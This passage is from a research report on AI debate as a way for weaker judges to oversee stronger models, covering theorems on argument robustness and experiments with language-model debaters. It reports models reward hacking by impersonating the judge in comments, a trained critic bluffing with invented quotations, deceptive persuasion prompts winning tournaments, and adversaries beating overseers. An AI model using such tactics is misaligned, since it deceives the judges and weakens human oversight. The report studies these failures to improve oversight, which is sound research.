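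Li and colleagues observe that this kind of robustness corresponds to a lottery with equal weights, while their lottery can give more weight to the subclaims that matter most. *How to Avoid Debate* also requires everyone to fix the whole computation at the start, whereas Li and colleagues fix only the rule for combining subclaims and let Alice build her argument as the debate proceeds.

A more capable Bob is still useful when arguments are fragile. Suppose all three subclaims must hold, exactly one is false at each level, and Bob picks the false one half the time instead of a third. His chance of picking it at all four levels rises from 1/81 to 1/16, and the number of debates needed falls from 371 to 72. If his hunches are unreliable, he can follow them in half the debates and choose at random in the rest. Doubling the number of debates then preserves the original guarantee.

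Bob doesn't need to be clever to handle obfuscated arguments either, because the limit on ρ excludes them. In the debate about a 617-digit number, Alice's claim required both halves of every range to be free of factors, so ρ was 2 at every step. With a limit of 1.5, Bob objects in the first round, and he would do the same if the number were prime.

### What Alice has to know

The requirements on Alice are much stricter. In the completeness theorem, an honest Alice wins every debate if she can split each claim that comes up into subclaims, answer every subclaim correctly, and keep ρ within the limit when all her answers are correct.

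If splitting a claim takes her time S and answering a subclaim takes time T, a debate with d levels and q subclaims per claim takes her time of order d(S + qT). With three subclaims and four levels, she gives 12 answers, because she expands only the claims that Bob draws. She doesn't know in advance which claims he will draw, so she must be able to answer any subclaim in the tree.

A higher limit on ρ lets Alice win with more fragile arguments. Suppose a claim needs a majority of three subclaims and only two of them are true. The claim is true, but if Alice answers correctly, ρ is 2, because an error about either true subclaim would overturn her conclusion. Under a limit of 1.5, she loses unless she can find a less fragile way to split the claim. Under a limit of 2, she can win with this split, but developers need 72 debates instead of 21. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between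 allowing fragile arguments and limiting the computation needed to verify them.

They also defend the limit on its own merits. If every step relies on imprecise human judgment, they argue, people should be suspicious of a conclusion that one mistaken step would overturn. This argument is less persuasive for long proofs and computer programs, where every line can matter.

### Slips add up over repeated debates

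A weak Bob is acceptable because developers can hold many debates and reject Alice's answer if she loses any of them. But the theorem assumes that an honest Alice never loses. The calculation below is this report's own and assumes that an honest Alice has a 1% chance of losing each debate, independently of the others.

Repeating the debate makes up for Bob's weakness but gives the first debater more chances to lose. With a majority rule and 21 debates, she loses at least one with probability 1 − 0.99²¹, so developers reject a correct answer about 19% of the time. If all subclaims must hold, developers need 371 debates and reject a correct answer about 98% of the time.

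The first debater must be very accurate to lose only 1% of debates. Bob draws four subclaims in each debate, so if she loses whenever she has answered any of them wrongly, she must answer 99.75% of them correctly. If Bob is dishonest and can recognise her mistakes, he will choose those subclaims, and her accuracy across all 12 answers must then be 99.92%. She may also lose because the person at the end makes a mistake, however accurate she is.

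Developers could instead reject Alice only after several losses. *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems* (Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets, 2008) studies this remedy for tests such as CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to tell people from programs. People sometimes fail these puzzles, and programs sometimes solve them. If a website requires users to solve all k puzzles, legitimate users will mostly fail if their error rate is much above 1/k. A 1% loss rate is well below 1/21 but well above 1/371, so an Alice who loses 1% of her debates would usually win 21 in a row but rarely 371.

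The website can accept anyone whose share of correct answers is above a threshold set between the typical scores of people and programs. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that this works even when an attacker with limited computation receives all the puzzles at once. In repeated debates, ordinary probability theory is enough to analyze the dishonest side, because Bob makes a new random draw each time and the risk to a lying Alice never falls below a fixed minimum.

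For the majority rule, a threshold works well. If developers hold 40 debates, about twice as many as before, and reject Alice when she loses three or more, they reject an honest Alice about 0.75% of the time and accept a lie at most 0.9% of the time.

If all subclaims must hold, the honest Alice loses 1% of her debates and a careful liar loses 1.23%. Telling them apart with the same reliability would take around 43,000 debates. If the honest Alice instead lost, say, 1.3% of her debates, no threshold would separate her from the liar.

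The gap also shrinks as debates get longer. If Alice is right about 99.75% of the subclaims that Bob draws and the majority rule applies, she loses about 2.5% of ten-level debates. A liar can lose as few as 1.7%.

A threshold also doesn't help if Alice keeps making the same serious mistake. Suppose the majority rule applies and she is wrong about one of her first three subclaims, but her argument is robust enough that her conclusion is still right. Bob draws that subclaim in a third of the debates. If she answers everything below it correctly, she loses all of those debates, because her answers contradict what she said about the subclaim. A liar who spreads errors as thinly as possible loses only a fifth.

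### How many judgments any Bob needs

Li and colleagues prove that if human judgment is a black box, no protocol can get by with many fewer debates, even when Bob and the judge have unlimited computation.

They combine an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker. It sees the whole tree of subclaims, may talk to Alice as much as it likes, and may choose each question to the black box in light of earlier answers. Suppose that ρ is the least fractional block sensitivity of any step in the tree when Alice's answers are all correct, and that the tree has d levels. To reach the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε whatever answers the black box gives, the checker needs at least

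(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

questions to the black box.

When all subclaims must hold, the argument is the same as for the reviewer and the 2²⁰⁰ responses. If all 81 subclaims at the bottom are true and the checker queries 40 of them on average, some subclaim has at most a 40/81 chance of being queried. If people judged that subclaim false, the original claim would be false, and the checker would miss this at least 41 times in 81.

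For the majority rule, the false subclaims come in sets of 16. If Alice picks two of three at random at every branching, each of the 81 subclaims at the bottom has a 16/81 chance of being in her set. A checker that examines m subclaims finds one in her set with probability at most 16m/81, averaged over her choices, so for at least one set the probability is no higher than that.

For a 1% error rate, the bound requires at least 5 questions under the majority rule and 80 out of 81 when all must hold. The lottery takes 21 and 371 questions, respectively, so the bound leaves room for improvement in particular cases. But both counts grow in proportion to ρᵈ, and no protocol of this kind can avoid that growth.

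The single-level version of the problem predates AI debate. In that version, someone claims to know a hidden string of bits, and a verifier checks the claim by reading some of the real bits. The verifier must accept if the claimed string is right, and reject at least half the time if the real string would give a different conclusion. Aaronson defined a quantity for the smallest expected number of bits the verifier must read, and Kulkarni and Tal report that it equals fractional block sensitivity up to a constant factor. In a debate, Alice's answers are the claimed string and the true answers are the real one. Li and colleagues extend this to d levels by proving that the sensitivities of the separate steps multiply.

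The bound counts every use of human judgment, including Bob's predictions of what people would say, so it doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, in which a person answers a single question but Bob has to predict all 81 judgments. A stronger Bob can save a person's time this way, but he can't reduce the number of judgments that somebody has to make or predict.

### Judgments that follow a pattern

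The theorem concerns one particular argument. The same claim may have another argument with a lower ρ, or a quick test that makes the tree unnecessary, as with prime numbers. The theorem also assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. If 81 subclaims were the same question in different words, the judge would need to ask it only once.

Limits on Alice's computation might also help. In the proof, a dishonest Alice behaves as she would if her claim were true. Li and colleagues suggest that a Bob who can solve the same problems as Alice might be able to exploit her limits, but they have no protocol in which he does so.

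Their other suggestion is to drop the black box. *How to Avoid Debate* gives an extreme example, where the answers come from a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial G that encodes all the questions and another, F, that encodes all the answers. The judge picks a random number u, asks her for G(u) and F(u), and makes one query to check that F(u) is the right answer to the question G(u). If any of her answers is wrong, F differs from the correct polynomial, and two different polynomials agree at few points. With 1,000 questions and a polynomial of degree 10, they agree at no more than 10,000 points out of at least 2¹²⁸. One query is therefore enough however fragile the argument is, as long as the prover doesn't have enough computation to break the commitment.

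However, the judge's query almost certainly won't correspond to a real question. Although a database can in principle be extended to answer it, a human reviewer can't be. *How to Avoid Debate* presents the result as a first step towards sources of judgment that a simple machine learning model could learn. Li and colleagues think it implausible that such methods will carry over to people, because someone would essentially have to read the code behind human judgment.

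Much weaker regularities could still help if real flaws are less isolated than the lower bound allows. Suppose all 81 subclaims must hold, but whenever one is false, at least nine others are false too, perhaps because they rely on the same faulty instrument. A lottery then picks a false one with probability at least 10/81, and 35 debates are about as likely to find a false subclaim as 371 would be if only one were false.

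## Experiments that vary the strength of debaters

Theorems can assume that one debater is limited and the other is ideal, but experiments with language models rarely test this case. Most of them remove Bob, strengthen both debaters together, or change only the judge. Removing Bob is the closest to the theory because it reduces his ability to zero.

### Removing the second debater

In *consultancy*, one adviser argues for an answer and the judge decides without hearing an opponent. In some versions the judge can question the adviser, and in some the experimenters choose which answer the adviser must defend. All of these versions put the judge in the same position as a debate in which Bob is silent. The theory predicts that this judge will accept more false statements than one who hears an able Bob, and that true statements will be no harder to defend.

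*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared consultancy with debate on problems whose solutions a computer can check: 976 programming problems from the CodeContests+ collection and 120 abstract reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Alice wrote a solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge read the solution alone, the solution with Alice's defence of it, or a debate between Alice and Bob.

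The same model played Alice and Bob. Bob could endorse or reject Alice's solution, so he was more like an honest reviewer than the Bob in the theorems, who always argues against her.

A judge who approves every solution can have high accuracy if most solutions are correct, so Elasky and colleagues scored judges by *macro-F1*, which averages a score for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and a score for how well it identifies wrong ones. If three quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all is right 75% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

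| Problems | Alice and Bob | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.140 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.140 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.157 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.014 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.002 (not significant) |

With simpler instructions to the judge, the first gain fell to 0.073 but remained significant.

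Where debate helped, the judge's errors changed as the theory predicts. The share of wrong solutions it approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy, while the share of correct solutions it rejected was about the same.

Bob's freedom to agree also helped Alice in one pairing. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct solutions when it saw them alone, but reading Bob's first statement raised its approval of them by 33 points. Bob could not have helped in this way if he had been required to attack every solution.

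In the two pairings where debate made no difference, Bob was about as good as the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, so he had little to add. The judges also did less of their own checking when he took part. In a sample of correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without Bob and 16–31% with him.

They conclude that debate helps when Bob is a better checker than the judge and the judge tests what he says. This is a plausible hypothesis rather than an established rule, because there are only five pairings and they differ in both task and models. The tests could also have missed gains of up to three to five points in the last two pairings.

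A second adviser who wrote and defended a separate solution was not an adequate substitute for Bob. With the larger Qwen debaters, the judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717, but this increase could be due to chance. With the smaller Qwen debaters, it fell from 0.694 to 0.638.

Most of Bob's benefit came from his first statement. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict on 94–99% of solutions whether it read only that statement or the full debate. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about the long exchanges that give debate its power in theory.

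### Training with and without an opponent

Elasky and colleagues did not train their debaters. Training makes judging harder, because Alice can learn to propose wrong solutions that the judge approves. This is called *reward hacking*.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on a proprietary set of competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The team compared three protocols. In A, Alice submits a solution and the judge rules on it. In AB, Bob criticises the solution before the judge rules. In ABA, Alice can also answer Bob's criticism before the ruling.

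Alice's accuracy on the test problems peaked at 72.6% under A and 74.7% under AB. When the team rewarded her for matching the known answers instead of convincing a judge, she reached 77.3%. Adding Bob therefore closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

More importantly, Alice's accuracy under A fell after its peak while her rewards kept rising. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 60% of the way through training almost all her solutions contained them. Under AB, she didn't learn these tricks, and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

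Bob seems to need to learn alongside Alice. In preliminary runs, the results with a Bob who did not learn were no better than the results without him. This fits the earlier example of a reviewer who always runs the same thousand tests, since Alice can learn what such a reviewer misses.

Training can also make Bob too persuasive. In early runs, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The team fixed this by limiting him to 150 words. In terms of the settled set, the limit makes true statements easier to defend against a dishonest Bob. But it also restricts an honest Bob, who may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

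### Changing only the judge

Elasky and colleagues gave their programming debates to a stronger judge without changing anything the debaters had written. The table shows the judge's macro-F1.

| What the judge reads | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Solution and Alice's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Solution and Bob's first statement | 0.846 | 0.847 |
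| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The stronger judge did much better than the weaker one without Bob, but hardly any better with him. The gain from debate over consultancy therefore fell from 0.140 to 0.033, although Bob's arguments were the same. Using that gain to measure Bob's ability would wrongly suggest that he had become weaker.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also kept the debaters fixed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. The study had 507 human judges in total. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single consultant did not improve it.

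The same debaters helped one language model judge and may have misled another. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

The Google DeepMind team weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Under AB, Bob then learned to bluff by inventing direct quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and these bluffs easily swayed the judge.

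Alice can't answer these accusations under AB, but she can under ABA. With the weak judge, the extra turn made verdicts more reliable and brought Alice's accuracy nearly to its level under AB with the normal judge. With the normal judge, the extra turn had not helped. Alice's replies were also flawed, as she used capital letters and accused Bob of misconduct. Still, the comparison suggests that an honest Alice's ability to defend herself matters more when the judge is weak.

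### Making both debaters stronger

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a passage that the judge could not see. They measured a debater's persuasiveness by how often the judge chose its answer, and strengthened debaters with best-of-N sampling, which generates several statements and keeps the most persuasive one. Judges answered more accurately when both debaters were more persuasive.

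Hiding the passage may explain part of this result. An honest debater can win by quoting the right lines, which takes less skill than finding a flaw in an argument that the judge can read. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge also sees the passage, and that Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found smaller gains over consultancy after extending the tests to mathematics, coding and logic.

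Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, strengthened debaters by improving their prompts. They began with 35 prompts in seven styles, including logic, authority, flattery and deception. In each of 20 generations, debaters using the prompts competed in a tournament over questions about a hidden text. The researchers then dropped the lower-rated half of the prompts in most styles, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. The debaters were Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters.

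In one run with the smallest model, prompts with higher Elo ratings also led to more accurate verdicts when a debater faced a copy of itself, with a correlation of 0.89. However, this run used only ten test questions, and one of the seven styles was deliberately bad at persuasion. Including very weak debaters makes a high correlation easier to obtain, but it provides little evidence about what happens when competent debaters improve further.

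Reedi and colleagues also compared prompts selected for winning with prompts selected for helping the judge find the right answer. Selecting for winning usually led to a smaller drop in accuracy from training to test questions, but with the 32-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, selecting for right answers did slightly better.

In a run with 100 questions, logical prompts led at first, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations, which is a reason for caution. Both debaters improve at once in these experiments, so a rise in accuracy could mean that honest debaters gained more from their new skill than dishonest ones did. It doesn't show what would have happened if only one had improved.

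### Whether honesty pays

Judge accuracy also depends on which answers the debaters choose to defend. Suppose a judge believes whatever Alice says, and she tells the truth 95% of the time. The judge is then 95% accurate, but Alice would get the same reward by lying.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring the reward for honesty directly. Their *agent score difference* is

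log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer when Alice argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer when she argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything, both are 1 and the score is zero.

They tested several protocols on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The debaters were two Claude 3.5 models, with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. To avoid infinite values, they reported a version of the score equal to twice the difference between the two probabilities.

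| Protocol | Score | p(true) − p(false) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument from Alice | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate rewarded honesty only slightly more than giving the judge no advice did, probably because the questions were easy enough for the judge to answer most of them alone. Consultancy, in which the judge could question Alice, did far worse than no advice.

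In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, consultancy did slightly better than showing the judge only the solution. Alice defended a solution she had produced herself, whereas Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instructed her to argue for the false answer as well as the true one. The harm from Bob's silence therefore depends on how often Alice is willing to lie.

In all four versions of debate, more persuasive debaters had a larger incentive to be honest. This is encouraging, but the trend is based on only five debater set-ups, and nobody knows whether it would continue for much stronger models.

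Two protocols can have the same score even though a different debater is weak in each. Suppose p(true) and p(false) are 0.9 and 0.5 in one protocol, and 0.5 and 0.1 in another, so the difference is 0.4 in both. In the first, an honest Alice usually convinces the judge, but Bob often fails to refute a lie. In the second, Bob refutes most lies, but an honest Alice often fails to defend the truth. Reporting the two probabilities separately would show which debater is weak.

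### Pitting a stronger debater against a weaker one

Testing whether limiting Alice does the same damage as limiting Bob requires debates between a weak honest debater and a strong dishonest one. Several experiments have part of this design.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study a weaker overseer, called the Guard, and a stronger adversary, called Houdini. They rate models by general ability and estimate how that ability affects performance in four games, including debate. They also consider overseeing a much stronger model in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

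Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If an overseer succeeds 90% of the time against a model 100 points stronger, four such stages cover a 400-point gap with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Dividing a large gap into more stages helps in games that favour the overseer, but a single stage seems to work best in games that favour the adversary.

Engels and colleagues estimate that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 points, compared with 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities) and 10.0% for a game about backdoors in code. Success becomes less likely in all the games as the gap grows.

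In the debate proposed by Irving and colleagues, the judge is the weaker overseer. On that reading, the 51.7% describes a judge who is falling behind a dishonest debater, and doesn't measure what happens when an honest debater falls behind. A debate also has three players, so the gap between two ratings can't show how much each player matters.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models debate one another in every combination over 145 moral and other subjective questions. This created unequal pairs, but the questions had no agreed answers, so there was no way to check whether the judge had chosen correctly.

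Models won more often when defending a position they had already favoured, which suggests that an honest debater might have an advantage over an equally able opponent. However, when another model compared the arguments outside the debate, it gave higher ratings to those that debaters had made against their own views. Speaking second was also an advantage when the debaters took turns, so an experiment that always lets Bob speak last could make Alice look weaker than she is.

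In the tournament run by Reedi and colleagues, two prompts with different ratings debated each other four times, so that each defended both the correct and the incorrect answer and spoke both first and second. The researchers added up the four results to decide which prompt was better, and they measured judge accuracy only in debates between identical debaters. Separating the results by which prompt defended the correct answer would show how often a stronger debater wins when it defends the incorrect one.

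The Google DeepMind team also made Alice and Bob unequal by pairing versions from different points in training. Alice's results against a fixed Bob improved for about the first 40% of training, and Bob's against a fixed Alice improved for about the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently. The versions were never far apart, and the team measured only who won, not whether the verdicts were right.

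Improving only Bob, the critic, may not raise accuracy much. The team reports that Gould and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy by adding a critic, but gained little more by strengthening the critic with best-of-N sampling.

### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou tried to train debaters to play the full prover-estimator game, in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims. They used reading-comprehension questions about passages of several thousand words. Alice and Bob started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and a larger commercial model judged the last subclaim. They trained Bob to match verdicts on the subclaims and trained Alice by reinforcement learning, updating her less often than Bob. They also tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

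Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative or near zero. Guan and Hou identify four of the theory's assumptions that failed.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bob's probabilities are accurate | They fluctuated without steady improvement |
| Alice's arguments are stable | Her subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
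| Debaters adapt well to each other | Alice hardly changed from the original model |
| The final judgments are reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correct answers |

In one sample debate, Bob gave every subclaim a probability close to 50%, even though he could read the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute these failures more to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn than to the models' small size. Their experiment can't establish this because it tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and they list limited scale and shallow debates among its limitations. The theorem also gives Bob far more computation than Alice, whereas in the experiment both started as the same model.

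The abstract describes debaters who exploit weaknesses in the estimator, but Alice barely changed during training, so she did not learn to exploit much. The results are better evidence that small models struggle to learn this game than that skilled debaters would play it dishonestly. Guan and Hou did not plant arguments with hidden flaws, so they did not test the protocol on the problem it is meant to solve.

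### Accuracy, persuasion and settled statements

These experiments report averages over questions, while the theorems describe which statements a debate can settle. If a protocol gives the right verdict 80% of the time, the average doesn't show whether it has an 80% chance of success on every question or always fails on the same fifth of them. Repeating the debate would help only in the first case.

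Complexity classes also describe how the required work grows as questions get longer, so even perfect accuracy on 976 programming problems would not show that a debate can settle every problem in NP. Failures would not rule it out either, because the debaters might have lacked knowledge or skill rather than computation.

Finding flaws is also a different skill from winning debates. The Google DeepMind team separated the two by training Bob on known answers. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. He could learn to recognise errors without learning to convince the judge of them, much like the provers in the earlier theorems who know an answer but can't prove it.

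The reverse also happened when Bob won debates with long criticisms and invented quotations. In the earlier human debates about physics, both debaters could recognise a false conclusion without being able to locate the mistake.

### Capping each debater on the same questions

None of these experiments limits Alice and Bob separately on the same questions and then measures whether the verdicts are correct. Existing models and problem sets would be enough for a first attempt.

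The researchers would choose problems with checkable answers and prepare one correct and one wrong solution to each. Alice would defend each solution and Bob would attack it. For correct solutions, the researchers would vary Alice's computation budget and give Bob the largest one. For wrong solutions, they would vary Bob's budget and give Alice the largest one. The budgets could be, for example, 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 words of hidden reasoning. The judge would stay the same throughout and would also rule on each solution without a debate, as a baseline.

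The first set of debates would measure how many true statements are rejected as Alice gets weaker, and the second would measure how many false statements are accepted as Bob gets weaker. Preparing the solutions in advance separates defending an answer from finding it. A second version of the experiment, in which Alice has to find her own solution, would show how much harder that makes her task.

Researchers should run each debate many times to distinguish questions the honest debater always loses from those they lose occasionally. Varying problem length would show whether the budget needed for a reliable verdict grows faster for Alice or for Bob. Some wrong solutions should contain flaws that neither debater can locate, since equal budgets may hurt Bob most in those cases.

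The dishonest debater also has to learn to exploit the honest debater's limit. If it has trained only against strong opponents, it may not discover that a weak Bob never checks the last step. Unless it is trained separately against each budget, the experiment would probably underestimate the damage the limit does.

Detecting small differences in accuracy requires many questions. Researchers would need about 1,100 questions at each budget to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, if they used different questions each time. With 120 puzzles, they could reliably detect only a fall of about 15 points. Using the same questions at every budget would require fewer, because differences in difficulty between questions would largely cancel out.
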